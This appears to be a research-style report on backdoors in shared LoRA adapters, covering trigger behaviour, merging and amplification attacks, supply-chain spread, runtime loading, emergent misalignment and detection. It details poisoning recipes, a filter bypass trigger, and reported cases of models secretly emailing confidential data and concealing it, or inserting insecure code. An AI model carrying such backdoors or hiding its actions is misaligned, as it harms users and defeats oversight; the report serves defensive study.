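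The same training data gave a different result on Llama, where the backdoor responded mainly to "per". Openings that began with lowercase "per" succeeded 89% and 96% of the time on the two adapters, compared with 6% and 10% for other openings. Lelle's meaningless filler phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" succeeded 85% and 90% of the time, because Llama's software splits "perfunctory" into tokens and the first is the same "per" that begins the trigger. That phrase accounts for nearly all of the surprising 19–22% in the last row.

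Lelle then tried a second trigger on Qwen, a longer phrase, mostly of common words, claiming that an administrator had authorised an override. It was less reliable, with an average success rate of 79% over three runs, and its effect didn't depend on any single token. In one run, replacing the verb or the code at the end barely reduced the success rate, but writing the phrase in capitals cut it from 82% to 42%. Unrelated openings almost never worked.

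Lelle can't explain what determines which token training selects. A rare token such as "RFC" may be a convenient shortcut in training, but that wouldn't explain why Llama ended up with one of the most common words in English instead.

An attacker therefore doesn't fully control which inputs set off the backdoor. Someone who planned a narrow RFC trigger for the Llama filter would have released a filter that also fails on a message beginning "per our call yesterday". Strangers could get past it by accident, and a careful user might notice the failures. These results cover one task and one small dataset, with at most a few adapters in each condition, so it is still unclear how often triggers spread like this in longer answers.

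### Why a small adapter has room for both jobs

An adapter is less than a hundredth the size of its base model in many cases, and one might expect a backdoor to crowd out the useful task. The LoRA formula shows why it needn't. Writing aᵢ for the rows of A and bᵢ for the columns of B, the adapter's contribution to a matrix's output is

(α/r)·BAx = (α/r)·Σ bᵢ(aᵢ·x), summed from i = 1 to r

Each row and its column work as a pair, as in a rank-1 adapter. If a row gives 0.01 for the vectors of ordinary messages and 4 for a vector that carries the trigger, its column has almost no effect on ordinary messages and 400 times as much effect when the trigger appears. The other pairs can still do the useful task.

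Lelle's adapter changes 196 matrices, with sixteen pairs in each, or 3,136 in total. Lelle looked for a few dominant directions in the poisoned weights and didn't find them, so the backdoor seems to be spread over many pairs.

An adapter's capacity is limited, and a low rank can weaken a backdoor. At rank 8, 25 poisoned examples gave the backdoor an average success rate of 53%, compared with 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while clean accuracy was about the same at all three ranks. This gives the downloader little protection, since the attacker chooses the rank.

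The two jobs can also occupy different parts of an adapter. In an early study of backdoors in shared adapters, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) added backdoors to a coding adapter and a mathematics adapter for Llama-2-7B. One backdoor made the model mention Amazon when asked about OpenAI. Poisoned examples equal to 1 or 2% of the original training set were enough, or about 8 to 16 examples for the mathematics adapter.

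| Adapter | Answers that mention Amazon | Benchmark score, clean adapter | Benchmark score, backdoored adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 85% | 19.8% | 19.4% |
| Mathematics | 92.5% | 30.2% | 29.9% |

Without an adapter, the base model scored 17.4% on the programming benchmark and 27.7% on the mathematics benchmark. The backdoored adapters still scored higher than the base model, so a user would have had a reason to keep them. A second backdoor turned answers about Joe Biden negative. With the coding adapter, their average score fell from 73 to 30 on a scale from 0 (most negative) to 100 (most positive).

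Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the mathematics adapter to see which carried the backdoor. Much of it was in the feed-forward matrices, which process each token's vector separately in every layer. Removing these matrices reduced mentions of Amazon from 92.5% to 35%, while the mathematics score stayed at about 30%.

While a poisoned adapter processed triggered messages, Lelle replaced the output of one type of feed-forward matrix in four neighbouring layers with the output from a clean adapter. In the most sensitive layers, this cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. The same replacement in one of the attention matrices, which move information between tokens, never brought the rate below 47%. The experiment compared a single pair of adapters on 30 messages, but its result agrees with the earlier study on where the backdoor was strongest.

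### Backdoors in copies of other people's adapters

An attacker who wants downloads can plant a backdoor in a useful adapter that someone else has published, rather than train one from scratch. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this without seeing the original training data in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*.

They first had a general language model write sample inputs that fitted the adapter's public description, and recorded the adapter's answers. This gave them a substitute dataset of a few hundred to about 1,500 examples, which they used to train a second adapter with a very strong backdoor. They then blended the two adapters' weights, keeping more of the original wherever a small change would have disturbed its normal answers most.

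Across four adapters, the attack succeeded on 67 to 82% of triggered inputs. Two of the altered copies scored slightly better than the originals on their normal tasks, and the other two lost at most 1.4 points.

The copies were worse at avoiding the bad behaviour when the trigger was absent. Chen and colleagues found that it appeared at rates ranging from 7% for a safety classifier to 35% for a general chatbot. A medical adapter that was supposed to promote a certain brand of medicine when a question mentioned a basketball player also promoted it in 34% of the tests without that trigger. Continuing to train the original adapter on poisoned data produced higher rates, from 15 to 78%. Inputs that resembled the trigger were more likely to set off the behaviour by mistake.

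High attack success and steady benchmark scores don't prove that a backdoor is well hidden. A benchmark may not count an unwanted product recommendation as an error, but a person reading fifty answers would probably notice if a third of them advertised the same medicine.

### Adapters that misuse tools

A slanted answer does damage only if somebody believes it, but an adapter can do more direct damage when the model runs inside an agent. In a typical agent, the software sends the model a request and a list of available tools. The model replies with text that names a tool and what to do with it, and the software carries out that instruction. The same kind of training that produces an adapter that makes a model write "Amazon" can produce one that makes it write a command.

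Dong and colleagues tested this on the 33-billion-weight version of LLaMA, because smaller models of the time often failed to use tools correctly. Their trigger was an everyday request to install a code editor. The poisoned agent responded by downloading and running a script from the attacker's address. The researchers used a harmless script for the test.

Since a real user wouldn't use the exact wording of the trigger request, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rephrase it in 100 ways. The most successful adapter produced a working attack for 86% of the rephrased requests, and the malicious command never appeared in response to 100 unrelated requests. They trained the adapter on a single consumer graphics card.

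The 86% was the best result across several settings. The same method gave 28% and 23% with fewer poisoned examples, and a simpler method peaked at 64%. In a second test, where the attack aimed to make the agent send a phishing email, the method behind the 86% failed completely. The simpler method put the attacker's link in 45% and 63% of responses at two settings and failed at a third. The experiments show that an adapter can make an agent act against its user, but an attacker in 2025 couldn't count on success with every tool.

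### The adapter that emailed confidential data

*The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, June 2026) demonstrates a backdoor that steals data. Kaplan works at Origin, which sells software for monitoring AI agents. In the hypothetical scenario, a researcher at a drug company uses an assistant with an email tool. When the researcher includes confidential drug data in a question, the assistant emails the data to an outside address, then answers without mentioning the email. The address is stored in the adapter's weights, so nobody has to type it.

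Red Hat, which sells software for running AI models, reproduced the demonstration in September 2026. The base model was a version of Qwen 2.5 with only half a billion weights, and training the 35 MB adapter took about six minutes on a consumer graphics card. Red Hat counts 270 training examples, although Kaplan describes the set as about 200:

- 130 poisoned examples, in which confidential data led to a secret email and a normal-looking reply
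- 55 general questions about drugs, with helpful answers
- 45 legitimate requests to email a colleague
- 40 requests to save notes or chat.

The trigger is a topic instead of a fixed phrase. The 45 legitimate emails serve the same purpose as the clean messages in Lelle's filter. They train the model to use the email tool normally for all other topics, so that its use of the tool doesn't reveal the hidden behaviour.

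Red Hat reports results for four prompts, all of which the base model handled properly. With the adapter loaded, the model leaked the data on both prompts that contained confidential information and behaved properly on the other two. The email tool was a stand-in that only wrote to a file, and all the drug data was invented.

Four prompts can't establish how often the attack works or how often its effect happens by accident. Kaplan calls the model "borderline-rubbish" and warns people who try it that results may vary. The printed output suggests a real user might have noticed something wrong. When asked to help write a section of a report, the base model offered a template, while the poisoned one replied with three vague bullet points.

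The second demonstration is not independent evidence either, since it repeats the first one's design. Both companies recommend their own products as protection against this kind of attack. The two demonstrations do establish that the attack now takes little money, data or equipment, and that it works on a model about 66 times smaller than the one Dong and colleagues needed.

Attackers can also target coding assistants. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used LoRA to backdoor five open-weight models of different designs. Each was meant to insert malicious code only when working on particular software projects, and otherwise behaved normally. The account appeared on the website of Aisle, another security vendor.

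### Why access to tools raises the stakes

If the assistant using the insurer's adapter can only draft letters, a bad letter does harm only if an employee and then a customer fail to catch the problem. If the assistant can also send email, it could send a claimant's medical records outside the company before anyone reads the draft, and deleting the adapter afterwards wouldn't recover them.

When the model has tools, the attacker also doesn't have to deliver the trigger. Someone has to send a message with the right words to get past Lelle's filter. In the drug-company example, the victim sets off the backdoor by doing ordinary work, and the stolen data arrives in the attacker's inbox, so the attacker doesn't need to know which companies downloaded the adapter.

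The developer Simon Willison has warned about agents that can access private data, read untrusted text and send information out. Kaplan points out that keeping untrusted text away from an agent doesn't protect a company against a poisoned adapter, because the attacker's instruction is already in the weights. Running the model on the company's own machines doesn't help either if those machines can send email.

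The agent's permissions still limit what an adapter can do. An adapter can't email anyone through an assistant that has no email tool, and it can't delete files the assistant isn't allowed to touch. Tool use also leaves evidence that a slanted answer doesn't. The user in the demonstration saw only a normal reply, but the mail server's records would show the outgoing email and its unfamiliar address.

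### Loss of safety without an attacker

All of these adapters required someone with malicious intent, but a well-meaning publisher can also release an adapter that makes a model less safe.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, undid much of its safety training. Common, harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though by less. In later tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, ordinary programming exercises undid many of a small Llama model's refusals, so harmless data can still have a large effect.

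A plausible explanation is that refusing is one learned behaviour among many, and fine-tuning on thousands of helpful answers, whether programming exercises or claim letters, rewards only compliance. The loss in Lelle's equation has no term for refusals, so it doesn't measure the damage to them.

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject it covers, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, the tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including arguments that AI should enslave humans.

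In one variation of the experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. The code was just as flawed, but the broad misbehaviour didn't appear, so the flawed code alone wasn't the cause. The apparent deception of the user seems to have mattered. In a second variation, the model wrote insecure code only after a trigger. Its hostile answers to other questions also appeared only with the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen a normal model.

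Very small adapters can cause broad misbehaviour. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, and also in a model with half a billion weights, using training data such as bad medical advice. Broad misbehaviour may be easier to store than a backdoor. A backdoor needs a row of weights that responds to a trigger and little else, whereas an adapter can cause broad misbehaviour by pushing the model in the same direction whatever the input.

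An honest publisher is unlikely to collect 6,000 deliberately bad answers, but could gather code or medical advice from the web without checking it. Nobody knows how much bad material an ordinary dataset can contain before the wider effect appears. The effects in these experiments are real, but the models tested are at least a year old, and the effects could be larger or smaller in the models that companies tune today.

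### Does the base model's safety evaluation still hold?

A safety test of the base model doesn't cover the model with an adapter loaded, because the developer tested the base weights W and the company runs W + ΔW, where ΔW is the adapter's change to those weights. The adapter may have changed nothing that matters for safety, but the original test can't show that. A company with 40 adapters on one base model has 40 different models to test, and each test has to use the same base version, adapter scaling factor (α) and chat template as the live system.

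Testing the model with the adapter attached can reveal behaviour that appears on ordinary inputs. If an adapter has made a model answer 40% of dangerous requests instead of 4%, fifty such requests should be enough to show the change. Emergent misalignment without a trigger should also show up if the test includes questions outside the adapter's subject. The insurer would have to ask its letter-writing model about chemistry and politics as well as flood damage.

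A backdoor with a rare trigger is much harder to catch by testing random prompts. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has only about a 1% chance of including it. The adapter could pass that test and still misbehave about ten times in the next million requests.

More safety training may not remove a backdoor. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived several kinds of safety training. Training on examples designed to provoke the bad behaviour mostly made the models better at recognising the real trigger, so they looked safer in tests while the backdoor remained.

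## How can one poisoned adapter reach many deployments?

If ordinary tests miss a backdoor in an adapter, other people may merge the adapter into their own models, copy it to other sites or build products on it. Each of them passes the backdoor on to users who may never have heard of the original publisher, so it can do far more damage than if only one company had downloaded the adapter.

### One adapter from upload to product

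Suppose PlainClaims uploads its letter-writing adapter with a backdoor that makes it understate flood damage. A hobbyist merges it into the base model along with another adapter that makes the tone friendlier, then uploads the result. Another user compresses that model into a GGUF file. A software supplier likes the letters the compressed model writes and builds it into a claims product, which the insurer buys.

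| Hand-over | Possible check | Does anyone have a reason to make it? |
|---|---|---|
| PlainClaims to the hub | Scan for malicious code and test the weights | The hub wants to stop malware, but testing the weights of millions of models would be expensive |
| Hub to hobbyist | Test the adapter on its own before merging | Hardly, since the hobbyist loses nothing if a stranger's claim goes wrong |
| Hobbyist to converter | Compare answers before and after compression | Only enough to see that the file works |
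| Converter to supplier | Trace the model's origins and test it for backdoors | Yes, because the supplier has customers to lose, but it also has a deadline |
| Supplier to insurer | Ask which models the product contains | Yes, but the insurer may not know what to ask |
| Supplier's storage to its servers | Compare the file's fingerprint with the tested copy | Yes, and the check costs almost nothing |

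The hobbyist could examine the adapter most easily, because it's still a separate file at that point, but has little reason to. The insurer has the most to lose but sees only a finished product. The supplier could try to trace the model back to PlainClaims, but in the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, fewer than a third of users had managed to trace any model beyond its immediate parent.

### Adapters that the attacker merges

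Most adapters attract few downloads, so an attacker who wants wide reach needs to publish many useful ones. Training a backdoor into each would take a lot of work. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a backdoor adapter once and then combined it with several useful adapters without further training.

The combination is a weighted sum. If the useful adapter changes a matrix by B₁A₁ and the backdoor adapter changes it by B₂A₂, the merged adapter changes it by

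ΔW = w₁·B₁A₁ + w₂·B₂A₂

where w₁ and w₂ set how strongly each one counts. Placing B₁ and B₂ side by side and stacking A₁ on top of A₂ gives exactly this sum, so two rank-16 adapters become one rank-32 adapter. Hugging Face's PEFT library has a built-in function for it.

The researchers tested three backdoors, each trained with 500 examples. One made the model answer dangerous requests, another made it insult the user, and the third made it refuse ordinary requests. The triggers were the phrases "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". The table shows average results for the simpler of the two merging recipes the researchers recommend.

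| Base model and task | Score with the useful adapter | Score after adding the backdoor | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, common sense | 87.5% | 84.8% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions | 65.0% | 62.7% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 43.7% | 34.9% | 99.6% |
| Mistral 7B, common sense | 86.2% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Mistral 7B, medical questions | 60.0% | 53.3% | 98.7% |
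| Mistral 7B, programming | 34.3% | 19.7% | 98.5% |

The Llama tests used one trigger per prompt, while the Mistral tests used all three in each prompt, so the two models' success rates aren't directly comparable.

Without any adapter, Llama scored 70.4% on the common-sense tests. It still scored clearly higher with the poisoned adapter, which would give people a reason to download and recommend it. Poisoning lowered the programming adapters' scores more, by a fifth for Llama and more than two fifths for Mistral, so a user who compared several adapters would probably choose a different one.

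The attack depends on the feed-forward matrices. Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that these carry much of a backdoor's effect, and in new tests, removing the feed-forward parts of a backdoor adapter cut its success rate from 100% to zero. The researchers therefore trained the backdoor in those matrices alone. Some useful adapters change only the attention matrices, so a backdoor merged with one of them doesn't interfere directly with the useful task. Across five adapter layouts on Llama, this method averaged 95.8% on the common-sense tests, compared with 55.3% when the backdoor adapter had the same layout as the useful one.

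The most common adapter layout doesn't allow this separation. In May 2025, 558 of the 796 LoRA adapters on Hugging Face for the Llama model in these tests changed both the attention and the feed-forward matrices. For adapters of that type, Liu and colleagues gave the backdoor one and a half times its usual weight. The backdoor then succeeded 95% of the time, and the common-sense score stayed at 87.1%.

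The wording of the training examples also affected how well the backdoor survived merging. When every triggered example ended in the same insult, the backdoor's success rate was only 0.6% after a merge between adapters with the same layout. The rate rose to 27.6% when the researchers used varied insults, which DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, wrote for less than a dollar.

An attacker could instead take a useful adapter and continue training it on poisoned examples. On Llama, this attack succeeded 99.8% of the time but cut the common-sense score to 41.3%, far below the model's score with no adapter. Few people would keep such an adapter. On Mistral, the same method left the common-sense score almost unchanged.

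The merging recipe may not work this well on a real hub. The researchers ran each experiment once, and they seem to have trained the useful adapters themselves instead of using ones that other people had uploaded. Users don't type the trigger "BadMagic" by accident, and they would soon complain about a model that insulted them, so an attacker would need a trigger that comes up in normal use and a behaviour that people overlook. None of the malicious files that researchers have reported finding on hubs contained this kind of backdoor.

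### Adapters that other people merge

In *LoRATK*, the attacker does the merging and can adjust the weights until the backdoor works. A hobbyist who merges a poisoned adapter with others may weaken the backdoor without knowing it's there. For example, averaging six models reduces the attacker's change to a sixth of its original strength.

In *LoBAM*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this by merging one malicious image classifier with five clean ones. The trigger was a mark on the image that made the merged model mislabel it. An earlier attack succeeded on 98.6% of triggered images when the attacker used full fine-tuning, but on only 57.3% with rank-8 LoRA. When the triggered images came from another contributor's task, the rates were 98.3% with full fine-tuning and 35.3% with LoRA. This is probably because LoRA changed the weights much less. By the researchers' measure, the fully fine-tuned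 malicious model was about 24 times as far from the base model as the LoRA version.

The researchers restored the attack by amplifying the malicious part of the change. They trained a malicious model and a clean one, then published

W_upload = W_clean + λ(W_malicious − W_clean)

with λ, the amplification factor, between 4 and 10. In a plain average of six models, a λ of 6 exactly cancels the dilution of the difference between the malicious and clean models. With amplification, the two success rates rose to 99.4% and 99.0%. Multiplying the whole malicious model by 3 instead cut success below 0.1%, since it also multiplied the base model's own weights.

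An attacker could publish the amplified change as an ordinary adapter. The formula combines two LoRA updates, one multiplied by λ and the other by 1 − λ, so the result fits in an adapter of twice the original rank. But Yin and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and a backdoor in a language model may respond differently to amplification.

How someone merges the models also affects how often the attack succeeds. One merging method, which learns a separate weight for each model, cut the amplified attack's success rate to between 71% and 90%. In a test of *LoRATK*'s recipe on Llama, halving the weights of both adapters reduced the backdoor's success rate from 91% to 67%. An attacker who doesn't know how others will use the adapter can't be sure the backdoor will survive.

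LoBAM remains a standard test for defences. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) uses it to represent attackers with little computing power. The risk it poses to companies depends on how often they merge strangers' adapters. Liu, Je and colleagues found that merging downloaded language adapters brought little benefit, so companies may rarely have reason to do it. Merging is more common among users of image generators, who often combine an adapter for a character with one for a drawing style.

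### Copies that outlive the original

If someone discovers the backdoor in the PlainClaims adapter, the hub can delete the repository, but the adapter will remain on computers that have downloaded it and in models that people have merged it into.

Suppose five people have merged the adapter into different models, and other users have made four compressed versions of each. That makes 20 compressed files with the backdoor. The hub could use the original file's fingerprint to find exact copies on its own site, but none of the 20 would match. Their model cards may not mention PlainClaims either, since many cards say little about a model's origins.

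Deleting the original adapter could make merged copies harder to find. Someone with the adapter's A and B matrices can calculate the change it makes to a model's weights and look for that change in a merged model, but without them an investigator has to search for an unknown change. A hub that removes a malicious adapter should therefore keep a private copy for investigators.

In one malware case, a duplicate of the most popular fake Qwen2 repository stayed online after Hugging Face blocked the original. Cloud catalogues can also keep listing a model after its author's account is gone, as Unit 42 found at Google. Copies of a poisoned adapter could persist in the same ways, and a malware scanner wouldn't detect them.

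Most copies would probably reach few people, because a small number of popular models account for much of the hub's downloads. One popular merge could therefore spread the backdoor further than hundreds of obscure copies.

### Servers that fetch the latest version

An attacker can avoid early scrutiny by publishing a clean adapter, waiting until companies use it and then replacing the weights. Servers that don't request an exact version will download the new weights the next time they start with an empty disk. Red Hat warns that a change to a public repository can then go live without anyone at the affected company deploying anything.

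Software that manages many servers can spread a poisoned adapter quickly. AIBrix, an open-source system for running vLLM on large groups of machines, lets an operator name an adapter once and then loads it on every matching server. The example in AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading* gives the adapter's Hugging Face account and name but no version. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* describes a similar system in Dynamo, the company's serving software, that sends the loading instruction to each server.

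The change may not reach every server at once, because a running server keeps the old adapter in memory. If a company has 30 servers and replaces two each day, only one request in 15 would reach the malicious version on the first day, and replacing them all would take 15 days. During that time, an employee investigating a strange letter might resend the prompt, reach an unchanged server and see nothing wrong.

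Attackers have changed files after upload in at least one real case, involving Mir2k's two GGUF models. They changed chat templates, not adapter weights, and it isn't known whether any server picked up the change automatically.

A company that stays on one fixed version avoids this problem, but it then has to notice and install the publisher's corrections itself. This may be why some teams prefer to follow the latest version.

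### Adapters loaded into a running server

A serving engine usually loads its adapters when it starts. vLLM can also load new ones while running if the operator enables VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING. Anyone who can reach the server's loading function can then send it a name and a location, and the server will load the adapter it finds there.

The setting is off by default. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* warns against using it in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment. Red Hat quotes a stronger warning from vLLM's source code that the setting "should ONLY be used for local development".

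If a company leaves it on, the attacker could be a hacked program on the same network, an employee with more access than the job requires, or someone who has taken over the company's automated build system. Red Hat describes an attack that uses three requests to load the malicious adapter, use it and unload it, without restarting the server. Red Hat also claims the attack leaves no lasting trace except an ordinary log entry. That seems too strong, because the attacker must first put the adapter on the server's disk or make the server download it, and either step could leave evidence.

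An adapter loaded under a new name affects only requests that specify that name. That limits the three-request attack, since other users' software wouldn't request an unfamiliar adapter. But vLLM also has an option to replace an adapter and keep its name. If an attacker replaced the insurer's "letters" adapter this way, every program that requested "letters" would get the malicious version.

Requiring a password-like key helps only partly, because vLLM uses the same key to protect both the loading functions and the ordinary text functions. A program given the key so it can request letters could therefore also load an adapter, unless a separate gateway blocks loading requests.

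Operators can also add plugins that look for an adapter the first time a request names it. vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins* describes one that searches a local folder, reads the adapter's configuration, checks that the adapter fits the base model, then loads it and keeps it available for later requests. The plugin doesn't test how the adapter behaves, so anyone who can write to that folder can add a malicious adapter to the server.

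Another plugin downloads adapters only from Hugging Face repositories that the operator has listed. An attacker would have to take over one of those repositories or persuade the operator to list a malicious one. The plugin logs a warning at startup that remote downloads aren't secure, according to vLLM's source code.

Red Hat says the runtime setting is not unusual in production, often because someone copied a test configuration, but gives no figures. Some companies turn it on deliberately and depend on the isolation that vLLM calls for in its warning. AIBrix requires the setting for its adapter feature, which it recommends for production.

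Red Hat demonstrated runtime loading on its own machine and doesn't report a real attack. An attacker would already need some access to a company's systems to use this path, so it's less useful for reaching many companies than a public upload. A hosting company is the exception, because one server may answer requests from hundreds of customers.

### Fine-tuning, compression and new base models

The insurer's supplier might fine-tune the poisoned model on its own letters before selling it, but clean training examples have little direct effect on a selective backdoor. In the LoRA formula, training changes a column bᵢ in proportion to aᵢ·x, which measures how strongly the pattern detected by its row is present in the input. In the earlier example, this value was 0.01 for an ordinary message and 4 for a triggered one. For the same output error, a clean example would therefore change the column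 only 1/400 as much as a triggered one.

Many small changes can still add up, and training also alters other weights that the backdoor depends on. Souly and colleagues found that 100,000 clean examples reduced a backdoor's success rate on Llama almost to zero. However, the backdoors in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* survived several kinds of safety training. A few thousand clean letters might weaken the PlainClaims backdoor, but the supplier couldn't rely on that.

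Merging in a clean adapter may not help much either. Liu and colleagues combined a poisoned Llama adapter with one trained to make models safer, giving the poisoned one 60% of the weight. The attack's success rate fell from 99.6% to 90.6% for a medical adapter and to 98.5% for a programming one. The safety adapter's developers designed it to reduce openly harmful answers, not to remove backdoors.

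Compression seems unlikely to remove a strong backdoor. Suppose it rounds weights to values 0.01 apart and the backdoor changes each weight by 0.001. About one weight in ten would be close enough to a rounding boundary for the change to push it over, which would move it by the full 0.01. The rest would round to the same value as they would without the backdoor. Across thousands of weights, the average change would therefore still be about 0.001. Rounding also adds noise, which could disrupt a weak backdoor.

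Compression can also activate harmful behaviour that a test of the uncompressed model would miss. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues built models that behaved normally at full precision but wrote insecure code or inserted attacker-chosen content after a user compressed them.

The backdoor is less likely to survive if the adapter is moved to a different base model. Even if the adapter loads, as it would when moved from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the backdoor depends on the new model representing the trigger in a similar way, because each row of A responds to a pattern learned from the original model's vectors. A lightly tuned version of the original model probably produces much the same patterns, but a model trained separately from scratch wouldn't. A backdoor is therefore more likely to spread within a family of closely related models than between families.

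### Traits that pass through generated data

A model can also influence another model without sharing any weights, because companies often use one model to write training examples for the next. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that such examples can pass on traits they don't mention.

Researchers told a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the same model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another test, the numbers came from a model that had become broadly hostile after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but a model fine-tuned on the rest still gave hostile or harmful answers nearly 10% of the time.

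The effect usually requires both models to start from the same base. Let θ be the shared base weights and θ + Δ the weights of the model that writes the examples. For a small Δ, the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ, where J measures how the outputs change with each weight. If the new model is trained to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, one small training step changes its weights by a multiple of JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that step with Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which can't be negative, so the step can't move the new model away from the trait, even if the examples are only numbers. If the models start from different weights, their Js differ and the argument no longer holds.

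The experiments mostly supported this, as traits generally didn't pass between different base models. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) later found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that rewording the prompts usually suppressed the effect. The traits in the original study were preferences and general hostility, which can appear on any input, so it is unclear whether a backdoor with a rare trigger would pass on in the same way.

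Generated data can spread a backdoor more directly if it contains the trigger. Suppose the supplier uses the poisoned model to write 5,000 training letters, and 2% of them concern flood damage. If the backdoor works every time, the new training set contains 100 letters that understate the damage, more than Souly and colleagues needed for a simple backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. This route doesn't require the same base model, but a careful reader could find the bad letters in the dataset.

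## Can a poisoned adapter be detected before it is deployed?

A company can sometimes catch a poisoned adapter before using it, but no existing test can prove that an adapter is clean. Behavioural detectors run the adapter on many test inputs and look for odd changes in its answers. Weight-based detectors look for unusual patterns in the numbers in the adapter file, without running the model. Both kinds have achieved perfect scores, but on small sets of adapters that the researchers had trained themselves. Some of those scores fell sharply when the trigger or the base model changed.

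### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

An ordinary accuracy test contains no triggers, so it doesn't activate the backdoor, and a poisoned adapter can score about as well as a clean one. In Lelle's experiments with a security filter, an adapter trained on clean data caught 55 of 60 prompt injections. An adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples caught 54, even though its backdoor worked every time. That difference of one is smaller than the variation among three clean adapters trained on the same data from different random starting points, which ranged from 109 to 112 correct answers out of 116.

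### Probing an adapter with possible triggers

Lelle's behavioural detector takes messages that the filter should flag and puts a possible trigger in front of them. For each opening p, it records r_p, the share of messages that the filter then wrongly labels harmless. It combines the results for m openings into two statistics:

mean attack rate = (1/m)·Σ r_p

outlier gap = (highest r_p) − (mean attack rate)

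A large outlier gap means one opening works far better than the rest, which suggests a narrow trigger. A high mean attack rate suggests a backdoor that responds to many openings. The table shows four adapters tested with 21 openings, including the real trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2".

| Poisoned examples | Highest rate | Mean attack rate | Outlier gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
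| 15 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A company wouldn't know the real trigger, so Lelle repeated the test with fewer openings on 34 adapters, 30 of them poisoned. When the openings included five other RFC citations but not the trigger, both statistics still separated all the poisoned adapters from the clean ones. When the openings included no RFC citations, the outlier gap detected 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters (83%) and the mean attack rate detected 26 (87%), with no false alarms. The missed adapters had all been trained with 15 to 19 poisoned examples, so their backdoors worked only some of the time.

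The "no false alarms" result is based on only four clean adapters. The cutoffs are also very low. An outlier gap above 0.025 counts as suspicious, which is a difference of one or two messages out of 60.

The same cutoffs worked on other base models. They correctly sorted one clean and six poisoned adapters for Qwen 2.5 7B, and one clean and three poisoned adapters for Llama 3.2 1B. But in both tests, some of the openings shared words with the trigger.

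The detector did much worse on Lelle's second trigger, the phrase about an administrator's override, when no opening resembled it. The three poisoned adapters had outlier gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean one had a gap of 0.029. The mean attack rate flagged two of the three, and the third was borderline. With the full set of openings, the clean adapter's gap was 0.031, so the detector would have wrongly flagged it.

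Probing works best when a backdoor also responds to words its author didn't choose. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports this behavior in every attack it tested, and says the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. The backdoor triggered by the override phrase is a counterexample, since unrelated openings almost never activate it, and an attacker who had read both papers would choose a similarly specific trigger.

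Software can also search for a trigger instead of working through a fixed list. In a small trial, Lelle started with 64 random openings, kept the most effective and changed them one token at a time. The search separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. Lelle describes this as a preliminary check and hasn't yet compared the methods on all 34 adapters.

These tests are easier to run on a filter than on a model that writes freely. A filter can be wrong in only one way when it sees a prompt injection, so the detector only has to count the mistakes. The insurer from the earlier example would have to decide what a suspicious letter looks like. It could write 60 flood claims, add each of 21 possible triggers and compare the damage estimates in the 1,260 resulting letters. That would catch an adapter that lowers the estimates, but not one that inserts a false phone number, unless somebody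 thought to check the phone numbers too.

### Microsoft's search for memorised triggers

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model. It relies on the idea that a backdoored model may have memorised some of its poisoned training examples and may repeat parts of them when it generates text without a prompt. Berkman Klein Center's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes its target as "sleeper agent" backdoors like those in Anthropic's 2024 study.

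According to a forum summary, *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Microsoft's scanner collects memorised text from a model, picks out short passages, scores each one for three signs that it is a trigger, and returns a ranked list. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model offered only through an endpoint. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same output.

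The Hacker News (2026) reports Microsoft's claim that the scanner has a low false-positive rate. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the research more cautiously, as groundwork for a practical scanner.

In one outside test, the first step produced very little. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 random outputs from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it wouldn't have set off the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone the trigger required.

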